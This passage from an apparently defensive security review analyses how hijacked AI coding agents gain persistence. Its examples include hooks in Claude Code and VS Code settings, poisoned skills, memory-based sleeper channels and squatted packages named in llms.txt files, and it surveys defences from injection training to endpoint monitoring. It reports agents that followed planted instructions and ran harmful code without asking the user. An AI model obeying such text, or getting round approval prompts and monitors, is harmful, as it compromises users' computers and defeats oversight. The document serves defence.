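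The hooks changed over time. In mid-May, *Mini Shai-Hulud Claude Code or VS Code Persistence Hook Injection Analytic* (Beardslee, 2026) described a version in which Claude Code's hook ran a script in VS Code's folder and VS Code's task ran a script in Claude Code's folder. Anyone who checked only one folder would find a command whose script was in the other.

In the 19 May wave, the worm also searched the computer's disk for other projects with Claude Code or VS Code settings and added its hooks to them, so it could reach projects that existed only on that computer. It installed background services in the operating system too, which could keep running after a developer had cleaned every project. Walton advises also checking the Claude Code settings in the user's home folder, because a hook there applies to every project.

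These package counts show how widely the attackers published the worm, but not how many computers ran it or how often a hook restarted it after someone removed the package.

A later wave relied more heavily on the hooks. On 8 July, npm stopped running installation scripts by default, which blocked the worm's usual way of starting. Yassin and Rapoport (2026), in *Shai-Hulud’s New Frontier*, describe a campaign less than a month later that affected more than 800 packages and used the same two triggers to start its code. Updating npm did not protect a repository that already contained those triggers. Quintero and Kapellmann Zafra (2026), in *Beyond source code*, argue that defenders now need a wider definition of a malicious file because of the files that coding agents trust.

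### Skills

A skill's instructions are in a file called SKILL.md, often with scripts alongside. At the start of each session, the agent program gives the model the name and description of every installed skill. It loads the full instructions only when the model selects the skill as relevant. Li and colleagues point out that an attacker can put instructions in the description and so influence even sessions that never use the skill. The scripts run as ordinary code, and only their output reaches the model.

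Users normally approve a skill once, and that approval covers later versions, so an attacker can change the files without asking again. The attacker may not need to change them at all. The skill that AIR used to take over agents contained nothing harmful when reviewers checked it, but its instructions sent the agent to an outside documentation page, where AIR's researchers later put the attack. They also scanned 142,836 published skills and found 17,822 that relied on at least one untrusted outside source of instructions. Whoever controls such a source can redirect the agent without accessing the user's computer.

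Deleting a malicious skill cuts off those routes, but the skill may already have written to AGENTS.md, CLAUDE.md or the agent's settings. Removing it from a marketplace does even less, because users have their own copies. Li and colleagues describe a malicious skill that reached more than 1.7 million installations in July 2026. The hosting platforms removed it within twelve hours of a warning, but it stayed on the computers of people who had installed it.

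#### Microsoft's poisoned-skill scenario

Microsoft has described how an attacker could use a skill to gain lasting control of an agent. Its example is OpenClaw, an open-source agent that people run on their own computers and message through chat apps or email.

The attacker first publishes a malicious skill on ClawHub, OpenClaw's public marketplace, and promotes it. A developer then installs it, or the agent does if its owner lets it install skills without approval. The skill gives the attacker access to the agent's tokens, settings and past conversations, and to the files that hold its instructions and tasks. The attacker then uses the tokens to act through the normal interfaces of online services, where the activity resembles legitimate automation.

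The attacker's last step is to make the access durable. They might schedule new runs of the agent, alter its existing tasks, or leave a dangerous tool approved so the agent never asks about it again. They might also add an account consent, which is the permission a user gives when an app asks to read their email or files. The online service stores that consent, so it remains even if the owner deletes everything on the computer. None of these changes requires a malicious program on disk, and each looks like something the owner could have chosen.

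Microsoft presents this as a plausible chain of events, not as an incident it investigated. The early steps have happened, though. In February 2026, researchers attributed at least 1,184 malicious skills on ClawHub to twelve accounts. Those skills stole passwords and keys, which doesn't require lasting control of the agent. Of the seven skill-related incidents that Li and colleagues analysed, only the configuration flaws in Claude Code fall under persistence, and researchers found those before any known attack. The evidence that criminals steal credentials through skills is much stronger than the evidence that they complete Microsoft's fifth step.

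### Memory and scheduled tasks

Agents such as OpenClaw usually keep more information between sessions than coding agents do. *When Claws Remember but Do Not Tell* (2026) describes a workspace of text files that hold the agent's identity, facts about its user, long-term memories and a dated log. A scheduler also starts the agent at set times to do background tasks. These runs use the same files as ordinary conversations, but the user may see much less of what happens. A false memory saved during a conversation on Monday could therefore affect an unattended task on Thursday night.

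An attack through memory works only if the agent saves the attacker's text and then acts on it in a later session. *Injection-Execution Dissociation* (2026) measures these steps separately. In the first session, the researchers ask an agent to find compliance rules in a collection of internal documents and save them to memory. They then discard the conversation, so that in later sessions the agent can learn of the attacker's rule only from the saved note. Finally, they test whether the agent follows the rule when it handles email about simulated projects. The researchers use only harmless actions and caution that success rates could differ for harmful ones. A model might routinely save a rule about routing email but refuse to save one about sending out passwords.

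#### Sleeper channels

Maloyan and Namiot (2026), in *Sleeper Channels and Provenance Gates*, extend the idea of delayed attacks beyond memory. In a sleeper channel, an attacker's text enters an agent through one route, stays there, and later causes an action through another route, without the attacker doing anything in between. The text might survive as a memory, a skill the agent wrote for itself, a changed file or a scheduled job. The later action might happen in another session or chat channel, reach other people, or run in a separate program after the agent has stopped.

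Their main example follows OpenClaw's code as it stood in April 2026. An attacker emails the owner a tip about a "daily health-check", with a web address the attacker controls. The agent summarises the email and saves the summary, including the address, in its memory. Days later, the owner asks the agent to set up the health check from the email. The agent finds the note and creates a scheduled job that reports to the attacker's address.

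OpenClaw allows only the owner to schedule jobs, but that rule doesn't stop the attack because the owner did make the request. The owner can see that the agent is scheduling something, but not that the address came from a stranger. The job then runs on schedule without another decision by the model. The attack works only if the owner has switched on scheduling and outgoing connections.

Maloyan and Namiot tested the last part of this chain on one advanced model, which they do not name. They gave it OpenClaw's own security warning, the saved note with markers showing that it came from outside, and the owner's request. The model produced a valid job with the attacker's address in 19 of 20 trials, and in 7 of 10 trials of a two-stage version. The warning is therefore unreliable protection for this model. The trials are weak evidence of how often such attacks would succeed in general, because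 they covered only one model and one scenario, and checked what the model wrote rather than what a running copy of OpenClaw did.

The paper outlines three other cases without testing them. In one, a member of a group chat gets the agent to create a malicious skill that the owner's private sessions later load. In another, a note from an email resurfaces when the owner asks about a related subject, and leads the agent to send out private information. In the third, the agent follows a web guide and adds the attacker's line to the owner's shell settings. Matsuoka reviewed public evidence up to 5 August 2026 for a larger version of this threat, in which a hidden instruction stays inactive in many agents until a later message makes them destroy data. He found examples of the separate parts but no recorded attack that combined them.

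As a defence, Maloyan and Namiot propose to record where each piece of text came from and to keep that record when the agent summarises or rewrites it. A separate program, which the model can't influence, then checks each action with lasting or outside effects, such as scheduling a job. If $\Pi_\alpha$ is the set of all sources that contributed to an action $\alpha$, and $\mathcal{T}$ is the set of sources the owner trusts, the action goes ahead only if

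$$\Pi_\alpha \subseteq \mathcal{T}$$

or if the owner has approved that exact action on a separate device. In the health-check example, the stranger's email is one of the sources, so the program blocks the job until the owner has approved it with the address in view.

They prove that, under seven assumptions, the check can't let an unapproved action through. The most demanding assumption is that every read and write passes through the system that records sources. Their prototype covers five of the ten points where this has to happen, and they tested it with stand-ins for parts of OpenClaw.

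The method could also be tiresome to use. It treats everything the model has processed in a session as a possible source of its next action. Once the agent has read a single email from a stranger, the owner must approve every later action of this kind in that session, including harmless ones. Maloyan and Namiot plan to measure that burden, and how well the defence works against real attempts, in a follow-up study whose design they have already fixed.

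## The case for stopping the takeover first

An attacker gains persistence only if the hijacked agent takes at least one harmful step, such as adding a login key or editing a hook. If the agent ignores the planted instruction, there is no backdoor for security software to find and there are no files to clean. The user also doesn't have to change how the computer is set up, so the agent can keep working under the same account and on the same files.

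Stopping the takeover also prevents harm that doesn't depend on persistence, such as the quick theft of a cloud key. A model that is harder to take over protects everyone who uses it, including hobbyists and small firms with no security staff, while endpoint monitoring and separate machines help only the people who set them up.

This argument applies only to hijacked agents, not to trojanised tools such as the October 2026 extension.

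### Training and limits

Developers train models to resist prompt injection by giving them tasks in which a web page, file or tool result contains a planted instruction. They reward the model for finishing the user's task and ignoring the planted instruction. OpenAI also trains its models to follow an "instruction hierarchy", in which instructions from the developer and the user outrank text that arrives through a tool. Models trained in these ways usually ignore the attacker's instructions, but they aren't guaranteed to.

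Agent programs add checks outside the model, such as the approval prompts in Claude Code's manual mode. A command allowlist names commands the agent may run without asking, such as the one that runs a project's tests. Other limits apply to whole kinds of action. For example, a company might let an agent read files but not change them, or make it stop before opening a network connection.

NVIDIA's *Practical Security Guidance for Sandboxing Agentic Workflows and Managing Execution Risk* combines these limits in tiers. A company first bans access to its most sensitive files, and users can't override the ban. The agent can then work freely in the project folder, except on configuration files, and has a few listed permissions elsewhere. Anything else needs the user's approval. If the tiers suit the work, the user sees few prompts and has more reason to read each one.

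Claude Code's auto mode and a similar Codex feature, auto-review, further reduce the number of permission prompts. Boris Cherny, who created Claude Code, made the boldest claim for this approach when Anthropic released Claude Opus 5 in July 2026. Anthropic combines the trained model with auto mode and with probes that check the model's internal activity for signs of an injection. ClawSouls' *The most exciting line was buried in a system card* quotes Cherny as writing that with all three, "the success rate for prompt injection attacks drops to ~0".

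### What the developers have measured

Anthropic and OpenAI publish a safety report, called a system card, with each major model. These cards now include attack success rates, which depend heavily on where the agent is working and how many attempts the attacker gets.

The coding figures in the table below come from Anthropic's June card for Claude Fable 5, as reported by Digital Applied (2026), a consultancy. The attacker in the coding test adapted the attack to the model's responses. The benchmark figures come from the July card for Opus 5, as reported in The Decoder's *Opus 5 may have solved browser-based prompt injection*. VentureBeat reported the February results for Opus 4.6.

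| Model | Setting | Attempts allowed | Attack success rate |
|---|---|---|---|
| Claude Opus 4.6 | Restricted coding environment, no added safeguards | 200 | 0% |
| Claude Opus 4.6 | Graphical desktop, no added safeguards | 1 | 17.8% |
| Claude Opus 4.6 | Graphical desktop, no added safeguards | 200 | 78.6% |
| Claude Opus 4.6 | Graphical desktop, with safeguards | 200 | 57.1% |
| Claude Opus 4.8 | Coding, adaptive attacker | 200 per scenario | 2.09% |
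| Claude Fable 5 | Coding, adaptive attacker | 200 per scenario | 0.41% |
| Claude Opus 4.8 | Benchmark by the security company Gray Swan | 15 | 5.5% |
| Claude Opus 5 | Benchmark by the security company Gray Swan | 15 | 2.0% |

Opus 5 also resisted every attack in a browser test with 129 scenarios. Attack success rates are clearly falling, and coding agents do much better than agents that operate a graphical desktop. But a perfect score in one test doesn't show that the problem is solved, even for coding agents. Opus 4.6 had a perfect score in February, yet the adaptive attacker had some success against the later Opus 4.8.

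Claude Opus 5.5 followed in September. According to Anthropic's *System Card* (2026), it matched or beat Opus 5 on every prompt-injection test in the card, but was more likely than earlier models to follow one kind of malicious instruction. Digital Matters' *Claude Opus 5.5 Prompt Injection* (2026) identifies this kind as instructions in text that users paste in themselves. This could matter to programmers, who often paste error messages and bug reports into an agent. The model may be treating pasted text as the user's own words, which an instruction hierarchy would encourage.

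In October, OpenAI's GPT-6 Sol scored 99.99% against direct injection, where the attacker writes to the model, and 97.13% against indirect injection, where the attack arrives through tools or outside content (Cross, 2026, *GPT-6 Sol Scores 97.13% on Indirect Injection Defense*). If the second score is the share of attacks that failed, about one in 35 succeeded. Coding agents mostly face indirect attacks. TechRepublic's *OpenAI’s GPT-5.6 Tests Show Prompt-Injection Gains and Agent Risks* (2026) describes the same pattern in an earlier model.

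OpenAI's and Anthropic's rates come from different tests, so they can't show which company's models are safer. The rates may also be out of date, since OpenAI and Anthropic released newer models, GPT-6.2 and Claude Fable 5.2, in November 2026. Outsiders have some part in this work. Dziemian, Lin and colleagues (2026) describe a large public competition in indirect prompt injection, and their co-authors include staff of Gray Swan, OpenAI, Anthropic, Meta and the US and British governments' AI institutes.

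### How a low rate adds up

Suppose each attempt has the same chance $p$ of success, and that one attempt doesn't affect the next. The chance that at least one of $n$ attempts succeeds is

$$P = 1-(1-p)^n$$

If each attempt has a 0.1% chance of success ($p = 0.001$), the chance of at least one success in 1,000 attempts is $1-0.999^{1000}$, or about 63%.

The formula tends to overstate the risk because real attempts aren't independent. The Decoder's *Claude Opus 4.5 resists prompt injections better than rivals* gives attack success rates for a late-2025 model of 4.7% after one attempt, 33.6% after ten and 63% after a hundred. Starting from 4.7%, the formula predicts 38% after ten attempts and 99% after a hundred. The measured rates are probably lower because some scenarios are much easier to attack than others. The easy ones are breached early, so later attempts go mostly into the very hard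 ones. Even so, the measured risk rose more than tenfold between the first attempt and the hundredth.

An attacker can subscribe to the same agent as the victim, test different wordings of a malicious instruction in private and publish only one that works. The average success rate over all the wordings is therefore a poor estimate of the success rate of the one that the victim's agent reads. A published text can also reach many agents at once. If each of 5,000 agents had a 0.1% chance of following it, the attacker could expect to hijack five.

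A vendor may notice and close an account that keeps testing prompt injections, and can train its next model on any attack that becomes public. An attacker who plants text in a GitHub issue may never learn why an agent ignored it, so they can't improve the text as easily as a tester can. These obstacles make attacks harder and may put off criminals who have easier targets, but they are less likely to stop someone who wants access to one particular company.

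### Approval prompts and commands that start other programs

Approval prompts work only if people read them, and users who have seen many harmless requests learn to approve the next one by default. NVIDIA warns of habituation, where developers who keep having to return to the agent start to approve risky actions without looking.

Saving the user's approvals reduces the number of prompts but creates another weakness. In NVIDIA's example, a developer lets an agent edit the shell's settings file once, for a good reason. If the agent program saves that approval, an attacker can later use the agent to add a line to the same file without the user seeing a prompt. NVIDIA therefore wants a fresh approval for each potentially dangerous action. This removes the weakness but brings back some of the prompts that caused the habit. Tiers ease this conflict by letting routine work proceed without prompts,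 and auto mode eases it by having a model make most of the decisions, so fewer depend on a bored user. But the model can be wrong, and an attacker can study its mistakes.

An allowlist doesn't restrict the programs that an allowed command starts, because the agent program can't monitor or control them. Attackers exploit this by using a permitted tool to run a forbidden one. For example, a developer who allows the test command in effect allows any code in the project's tests, which the agent may have just downloaded from a stranger.

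Shortening the allowlist and having the agent read a script before running it both help a little. But a coding agent is useful largely because it runs new code and sees what happens, so a list strict enough to exclude unknown code would exclude much of its work. NVIDIA recommends having the operating system enforce the limits, because those limits also cover every program that a command starts. It regards command lists as a backup in case someone misconfigures the sandbox.

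### Harmful code that looks like ordinary work

In NVIDIA's 2025 demonstration, Cursor refused a suspicious command and then installed a package that did the same harm. Research published in August 2026 suggests that an attacker may not need to plant any text.

Many websites now have files called llms.txt and llms-full.txt, which summarise the site for AI agents and often tell them how to install the company's software. Researchers checked 6,214 live domains belonging to defence contractors, Fortune 500 companies and large technology firms and found 8,265 of these files, according to TechRadar's *Top AI tools including Claude, Codex, and Hermes installed suspicious code*. On 120 of the domains, or about 2%, a file pointed to a package name or web domain that nobody had registered. This can happen when a company renames or abandons a package, someone copies a name incorrectly, or a model writing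 the documentation invents a name.

The researchers then registered some of the unclaimed names and published packages that contacted them when installed. A computer at a Fortune 500 company contacted them in less than an hour, and "a few dozen more" followed. The agents that installed the packages included Claude, Codex and Nous Research's Hermes.

These agents were following a company's genuine documentation on its own site. The text contained no hostile instruction for a model to recognise, so training against prompt injection is a poor fit for this problem. TechRadar suggests that companies correct their files and that agents stop treating documentation as instructions to execute, but doubts that agents will change soon. A company could also limit its agents to packages that its staff have approved. This would block most unknown packages, but it would delay developers whenever they need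 a new one. The study shows that the mistake happens on real corporate computers, but not how often, since nobody knows how many agents read the files and installed nothing.

In mid-2026, the AI Now Institute, a research group critical of the AI industry, tested a deliberate version of this problem on Claude Code and Codex. Claude Code ran in auto mode with three Claude models, the strongest of them Opus 4.8, and Codex ran in auto-review mode with GPT-5.5. The researchers added a harmful program to a real open-source library, along with documentation that made running the program look like a normal part of checking the code. When told to review the library's security, both agents ran the program without asking the user. The researchers had designed the attack for Claude Code, but it worked on Codex without changes.

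Two of the models were also asked directly whether the library contained any prompt injection, and neither found it. Claude Code did better against a cruder attack earlier in the year. The maintainer of jqwik, a Java testing library, had added an instruction telling agents to delete code. Claude Code detected it and stopped, but some other agents did not. Current defences seem better at catching injected text that looks like an attack than injected text that fits the task.

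The AI Now test demonstrated the attack on models that Anthropic and OpenAI have since replaced, and it didn't measure how often the attack would succeed. People should probably review untrusted code in manual mode, but many would still approve the attack's command, because the approval prompt would show a command to run a security check during a security review.

### Assume prompt injection

In August 2025, the security expert Bruce Schneier wrote that "we have zero agentic AI systems that are secure against these attacks" (quoted in Willison, 2025). Models have improved a great deal since, but OpenAI acknowledged in December 2025 that prompt injection may never be fully solved, and even the best recent results come from tests against a limited set of attacks.

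"Assume prompt injection" is a rule for designing systems. Designers take it as given that an attacker will sooner or later control an agent's actions, then ask what that attacker could reach and what would remain afterwards. The rule doesn't mean that every attack will succeed or that training is pointless. Cutting the success rate from 2% to 0.2% is very valuable, because it means a tenth as many hijacked agents. But each remaining hijack can do as much damage as before, and a backdoor from a single success can last for months.

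NVIDIA's rule for configuration files follows from this reasoning. The company recommends that an agent never be able to change its own hooks, tool-server settings or instruction files, even with the user's approval. People would have to edit those files by hand, which is a nuisance when they want help setting up a project, but an attacker who hijacks one session couldn't use the files to control the next. The rule has to apply to every program the agent starts, so the agent's own checks can't enforce it alone.

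Model developers don't rely on training alone. OpenAI combines it with sandboxing, monitoring and safeguards that block actions, according to its November 2026 paper *Managing frontier AI risk*. The same reasoning supports protecting company laptops on which developers run agents, so that something other than the model can detect or block a new startup entry or login key.

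## The case for anti-malware and endpoint monitoring

A company can let agents run on its developers' existing laptops and monitor those laptops closely. An attacker can phrase a malicious instruction in endless ways, but has far fewer ways to regain access after a restart. Regaining access requires a change to the computer, such as a new file in a startup folder, a line in the shell's settings or a hook, no matter which instruction persuaded the agent. The operating system carries out these changes, so monitoring software that works at the same level can record them and often stop them.

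Endpoint monitoring also covers trojanised tools, because a new startup entry leaves the same record whether a hijacked model or an attacker's extension created it. Developers can keep their usual files and tools, and many companies already have the software and staff for monitoring. However, the argument applies only to changes on the computer, not to account consents, which an online service stores.

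Hernández and Lo Prete (2026) point out in *AI coding agents are running on your machines* that an agent's own safety checks run inside the agent's process, with the user's permissions, so a hijacked agent may be able to switch them off. It can't switch off a monitor in the kernel unless the attacker also gains administrator rights. Hernández and Lo Prete therefore write rules that detect the result, such as an agent reading a file of passwords, regardless of how the attacker caused it.

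Most of those who make this case in public sell monitoring. Hernández and Lo Prete work for Sysdig, which offers their rules to its customers. CrowdStrike, one of the largest EDR companies, argues in *AIDR* (2026) that the endpoint is the "only one vantage point" from which to observe and control agents in real time. The company was announcing a product it had not yet released. It also reports that agents now trigger 2.5 times as many leads for its threat hunters as people do, but it does not say how many of those leads were attacks.

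### How anti-malware recognises a threat

Anti-malware usually checks a file when it arrives on the disk and again when someone tries to run it. It first compares the file with signatures of known malware. The simplest signature is a hash, a short fingerprint calculated from the file's contents, which matches only an exact copy. Broader signatures describe pieces of text or code that a whole family of malware shares. If nothing matches, the software can check the file's reputation, which depends on how many other computers have it, who signed it and where it came from. It can also let the program start, watch its behaviour and stop it if, for example, it begins to read saved browser passwords.

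Signatures work best when an attacker uses a skill to deliver known malware. VirusTotal's *From Automation to Infection* (2026) describes a "Yahoo Finance" skill for OpenClaw, one of 314 malicious skills from the same publisher. VirusTotal checks files with about seventy anti-malware engines, and none flagged the skill. The package contained almost no code, only instructions to download and run something else. On a Mac, those instructions led through two scripts to a program that 16 engines flagged. It was a version of Atomic Stealer, which steals passwords, browser cookies and cryptocurrency wallets.

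An audit by Koi Security, reported by The Hacker News (2026), found 341 malicious skills among 2,857 on ClawHub, and 335 of them led to Atomic Stealer. Anti-malware that recognised Atomic Stealer could have interrupted nearly all of those attacks at the last step, however the attackers worded the skills. But 16 of about seventy engines is a minority, and criminals often repackage a program so that old signatures no longer match.

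*ClawHub Security Signals* (Koc, Rivera and colleagues, 2026) compared scanners on 67,453 skills from the same marketplace. VirusTotal flagged 150 of the 206 skills that ClawHub judged malicious (72.8%), but only 12.7% of the 25,504 it judged suspicious. Many of the suspicious skills contained no known malware but asked for too much access or didn't explain what they did. The 72.8% is probably higher than VirusTotal's true detection rate, because ClawHub's verdicts come from an AI model that receives the VirusTotal result as part of its evidence.

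Results are much worse for attacks that nobody has reported before. In *AgentTrap* (2026), a test of how agents handle malicious skills, researchers uploaded 91 of these skills to VirusTotal, which flagged none. ClawHub now blocks downloads of skills that scans mark as malicious, but OpenClaw itself warns that the scans "won't catch everything", as quoted by Socket, a company that screens software packages.

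Evidence of behaviour helps fill this gap. In *The Devil Wears Markdown*, Truong-Le, Bennoui and colleagues (2026) tested detectors on 80 malicious and 60 harmless skills. Cisco's skill scanner, in its default setting, found 91% of the malicious skills but flagged 33 of the 60 harmless ones. The researchers' own system had an agent try each skill in a sandbox and recorded what the agent did and any dangerous steps the agent declined to take. A model then judged the evidence.

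They scored the results with F1, which combines the share of malicious skills found (recall, $R$) with the share of alarms that were correct (precision, $P$):

$$F_1 = \frac{2PR}{P+R}$$

The model scored 0.70 when given only the skill's contents, 0.85 with the sandbox records added, and 0.89 with pattern matches added as well. The full system found 68 of the 80 malicious skills, with five false alarms. A sandbox trial can still miss an attack that waits for a certain date or file, whereas security software on the user's computer is present when the attack runs.

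Reputation is less useful on a developer's computer, where a newly compiled program has no history. Sophos' *When AI agents look like attackers* notes that one set of the company's rules blocked little-known programs that agents were trying to run, and none of those programs appeared malicious.

### From an agent's command to an alert

EDR monitors activity across the whole computer instead of judging one file at a time. A sensor with high privileges records each new process, including its command, its account and the parent process that started it. The sensor also records file changes and network connections, and sends these records to a central server. The software links parent processes to their children in a tree that shows which program led to which action.

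An agent fills this tree quickly. Hernández and Lo Prete recorded one session in which the agent went through its loop five times in ten seconds, each time opening a shell, running a command and closing the shell. The developer saw a single answer, while the monitor recorded 64 program starts and several outgoing connections.

Rules for finding an agent in the process tree have to account for how it runs. Claude Code and Codex run as their own programs, but Gemini CLI runs inside Node.js, which many unrelated tools also use. A rule for Gemini CLI therefore has to check the path of the script that Node.js is running.

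Sophos, which sells EDR software, gives an example of such a chain from a Windows computer. Cursor started PowerShell, a command shell, to run a script from a temporary folder, as agents routinely do. The script then tried to write a second script to the user's Startup folder. A Sophos rule blocked the write because it allows only trusted, widely used installers to change that folder.

An alert about such an event can show an analyst the whole chain, from Cursor to PowerShell to the file. The analyst can read the script, ask the developer what the agent was doing, and search other computers for the same file. If the case looks serious, the analyst can isolate the computer, which cuts its network connections except the one to the EDR server. Isolation would close a reverse shell or a login tunnel while the investigation continues.

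The file's name suggested that it would launch an application called EZConvert. Sophos didn't have the script's contents and couldn't tell whether the user had wanted it. The block prevented the startup entry either way, which is an advantage over any defence that has to work out the agent's intentions. But a developer who wanted EZConvert to open at sign-in would have had to find another way.

The October 2026 extension made the same kind of changes, and Phorion says its Mac EDR software detected them. A rule that only raises an alert leaves the entry in place until somebody removes it, so a company needs staff who respond promptly.

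#### When the entry runs later

A process tree is less helpful once an attacker has established persistence. If a hijacked agent adds an hourly cron entry and then exits, cron later starts the attacker's script, and the tree shows cron, not the agent, as the script's parent. The EDR server may still have a record of the agent adding the entry, but the analyst has to find that record and connect it to the script.

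*AgentLoupe* (Bao, Liu and colleagues, 2026) describes a Linux tool that keeps this connection. The tool reads the agent's messages to the model just before encryption and gives each exchange a label. Any process the agent starts inherits the label, and so does any file that process writes. A program that later opens or runs the file also inherits the label, even if the agent has been closed for hours.

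The researchers ran Claude Code and staged two attacks. In the first, the agent created a cron entry that opened a reverse shell an hour later. In the second, one session planted an instruction in AGENTS.md and a later session followed it. AgentLoupe traced each attack back to the exchange with the model that had caused it. The second result is more unusual because ordinary monitoring records a change to AGENTS.md only as an edit to a text file.

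The tool made three programming tasks take 4.5% to 8% longer, so speed is not a major obstacle. Its accuracy is less certain, because two staged attacks are too few to estimate how often it would miss a link or label too much, and Bao and colleagues haven't measured either error. They also report no test across a restart, which normally clears the kernel memory where the labels are kept.

#### Adding the agent's own messages

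Ordinary EDR records what an agent did but not the text that led to it. Chris Corde, SentinelOne's product chief, goes further in *SentinelOne’s Chris Corde On Why Traditional EDR Is ‘Flying Blind’* (Alspach, 2026), saying of activities inside agent platforms that "you can’t actually see them with traditional EDRs". SentinelOne has a newer product to sell, and the claim is too broad when applied to persistence, since Sophos' ordinary rules caught the startup entry without any data from the conversation. Corde's point is stronger for actions that happen entirely inside the agent or an online service.

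Vendors are now extending endpoint monitoring to the text it has been missing, such as prompts and tool results. A preview feature in Microsoft's Defender security software uses the same agent hooks that attackers have used for persistence. It scans the user's prompt, each tool request before it runs, and each result that comes back. If it finds an injected instruction, it can block the action or, in audit mode, let it continue and raise an alert that includes the process tree. A separate safeguard, tamper protection, prevents unauthorised changes to the setting that turns the scanning on.

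This could stop a takeover before anything changes on the disk, but it brings back the problem of recognising hostile text. The feature supports only Claude Code and GitHub Copilot CLI. In July 2026, CrowdStrike described a similar plan to link each prompt to the processes and file changes that followed, so that an analyst could trace a stolen password to a particular skill.

### Finding the agents

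A company can apply special rules to agents only if it knows where they are. Microsoft Defender has an inventory, also in preview, that finds supported agents on Windows computers and lists some of their tool servers. It counts each combination of user, computer and type of agent once, so a developer who runs Claude Code in fifteen project folders appears as one entry. It also shows what the user can access, which helps staff decide which agents to examine first.

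It works from a list of known products, but a programmer can write an unlisted agent in a few dozen lines of code. *Detecting Shadow AI* (Canale and Soulis, 2026) tested whether software can find such agents too. The study concerns agents that employees run without approval, not agents under attack, but it is relevant here because a company's agent-specific rules won't cover agents the company can't find.

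Canale and Soulis argue that behaviour alone can't identify an agent. An agent keeps a connection to an online service and runs commands in a shell, but so do many ordinary developer tools. They describe "behavioural twins", two programs that do the same things but contact different services. If $\beta(p)$ is everything a detector can observe about the behaviour of program $p$, and $a$ and $b$ are twins, then for any detector $f$ that uses only behaviour,

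$$\beta(a)=\beta(b) \;\Rightarrow\; f(\beta(a))=f(\beta(b))$$

The detector must flag both or neither, so if only one of them is an agent, it makes a mistake either way. The proof is trivial, and it does not rule out a detector that observes finer details, such as the timing of a model's replies.

Their program, Agent Detector, therefore combines behaviour with identity. It looks for a process that is connected to a known AI service and has also started a shell. It also checks installed software, agent settings and Windows' records of programs that have run. Its catalogue lists 39 tools and has 184 entries for online services. A scan takes about 0.15 seconds and is meant to run every hour. The program shows the user a notice instead of blocking the agent.

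#### The tests and their results

The researchers wrote twelve simple agents in Python, Node.js and PowerShell. Most contacted a real AI service with an invalid key and sent harmless commands to a shell. Others used a model server on the same computer, controlled a browser or ran under a misleading program name. There were also three AI components that weren't complete agents, such as a tool server running alone.

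The researchers used nine harmless tasks to test for false alarms. Three were harmless counterparts of the agents that contacted services such as npm's registry. Five were common developer jobs, such as installing a package or building a program, and the last was a loop of Git commands with an AI-related setting in its environment. They ran everything five times on one Windows 11 laptop and counted the result that occurred in most runs.

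| Detector | Agents found, of 12 | AI components found, of 3 | Harmless tasks flagged, of 9 |
|---|---|---|---|
| Known program names | 0 | 0 | 0 |
| Script interpreter with a secure web connection and a shell | 9 | 1 | 4 |
| Any program with a secure web connection and a shell | 10 | 1 | 4 |
| Agent Detector | 12 | 3 | 0 |

Both behaviour rules flagged all three twins and the installation of an npm package. On the researchers' laptop, the broader rule also flagged VS Code and Windows Explorer.

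Agent Detector's perfect score overstates how well it works, as Canale and Soulis acknowledge. They had corrected the program after seeing its errors on five of these cases. Two of the twelve agents turned up in only three of the five runs, and when the researchers repeated the tests with administrator rights, the program missed one of them every time. It also scanned each agent within seconds of its start, while a company would scan once an hour.

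That delay matters because many AI services share internet addresses with unrelated websites. To tell them apart, Agent Detector checks the names that Windows has recently looked up, but Windows keeps these for only one to five minutes. An hourly scan will usually miss an agent that connected to such a service earlier and kept the connection open. Anthropic's service doesn't have this problem because it has its own addresses. But an agent using it still appeared in only 15 of 40 scans at random moments, because it closed its connection between requests.

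Three further cases defeated Agent Detector completely:

- An agent that ran for five seconds had gone before the scan began.
- An agent inside the Windows Subsystem for Linux (WSL 2), which runs Linux in a small virtual machine, didn't appear in Windows' lists of processes and connections.
- An agent that reached its model through an unlisted intermediary looked like any other script with a web connection.

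Hourly scans can miss an agent that runs for only five seconds, but this is much less of a problem for EDR, which records continuously. Canale and Soulis suggest a rule to detect a process that looks up an AI service's address and then starts a shell, but they didn't test it. WSL 2 is harder to monitor because it has its own kernel. A hijacked agent there could edit the Linux user's .bashrc or cron jobs, so a company that allows WSL 2 on its laptops should monitor inside it as well.

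### Checking files and protecting the records

EDR rules mainly detect changes as they happen, and an integrity check can find changes they missed. The company records the state of important files while the computer is known to be clean, then regularly compares the files with that record and reviews any differences. The check should cover startup folders, scheduled tasks, LaunchAgents, cron schedules, shell settings and authorised SSH keys, as well as an agent's instruction files, hooks, tool-server settings and skills.

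Project folders have to be compared with a version that a person has reviewed. Mini Shai-Hulud added its hooks to the project's history on GitHub, so a developer's copy could match the official version exactly and still be infected. For agents with long-term memory, Microsoft recommends regularly checking the saved instructions for unexpected rules and newly trusted sources. A person has to read these instructions, because a false memory may be an ordinary sentence.

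One of Sysdig's four rules raises an alert when a program outside the agent's family of processes reads or changes files in the agent's settings folder. This is a good way to catch malware that steals an agent's login token or adds a hook for all projects. The rule doesn't cover a hijacked agent that edits its own settings, as in the attack on Codex through the Downloads folder, so the integrity check is still necessary. The other three rules raise alerts when an agent is installed, when sensitive files are read, and when an agent is launched with options that switch off its safety checks. The last alert might have exposed the malicious extension that Pillar Security found, which started agents in their most permissive mode.

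These records are useful only if the attacker can't change them. An agent's own log is often a file the user owns, so a hijacked agent can delete or rewrite it. EDR software avoids this by running with higher privileges and copying events to a server as they occur. Even a protected log can contain false entries. Canale and Soulis warn that any program running as the user can write to the Windows event log under their detector's name. They advise companies to accept only scan results that carry the identifier of Windows' SYSTEM account. They also treat a full day without results as a warning, since someone may have removed the detector.

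#### Microsoft's searches

Microsoft has published searches, mainly about OpenClaw, that Defender customers can run over the past thirty days of these records. The first lists every process whose name or command includes OpenClaw or one of its two earlier names, along with the computer and account, so that staff can check whether each one belongs to an approved trial. A related search lists the skills installed from ClawHub, starting with those on the fewest computers, because rare skills deserve a closer look.

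Another search finds OpenClaw processes that have started a shell or a download tool. Agents do this in normal use, so Microsoft advises staff to begin with cases where the new process touches stored passwords, installs a package or connects to an unusual address. Other searches find OpenClaw processes that have begun to accept incoming connections, sudden changes in VS Code's extension folders, and online apps with extensive permissions, whose access leaves no trace on the laptop.

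The OpenClaw searches rely on names, so they won't find a renamed copy or a different agent unless staff adapt them. None of them directly checks for a new startup entry or a changed hook, so a company would need to add searches for those.

Microsoft sells Defender but doesn't think monitoring is enough to make every agent safe to run on an ordinary computer. It describes OpenClaw as unsuitable for a standard workstation and advises companies that want to try it to use a dedicated virtual machine or a separate physical computer, monitor it continuously and be ready to rebuild the machine.

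## The case for separating the agent from the user's computer

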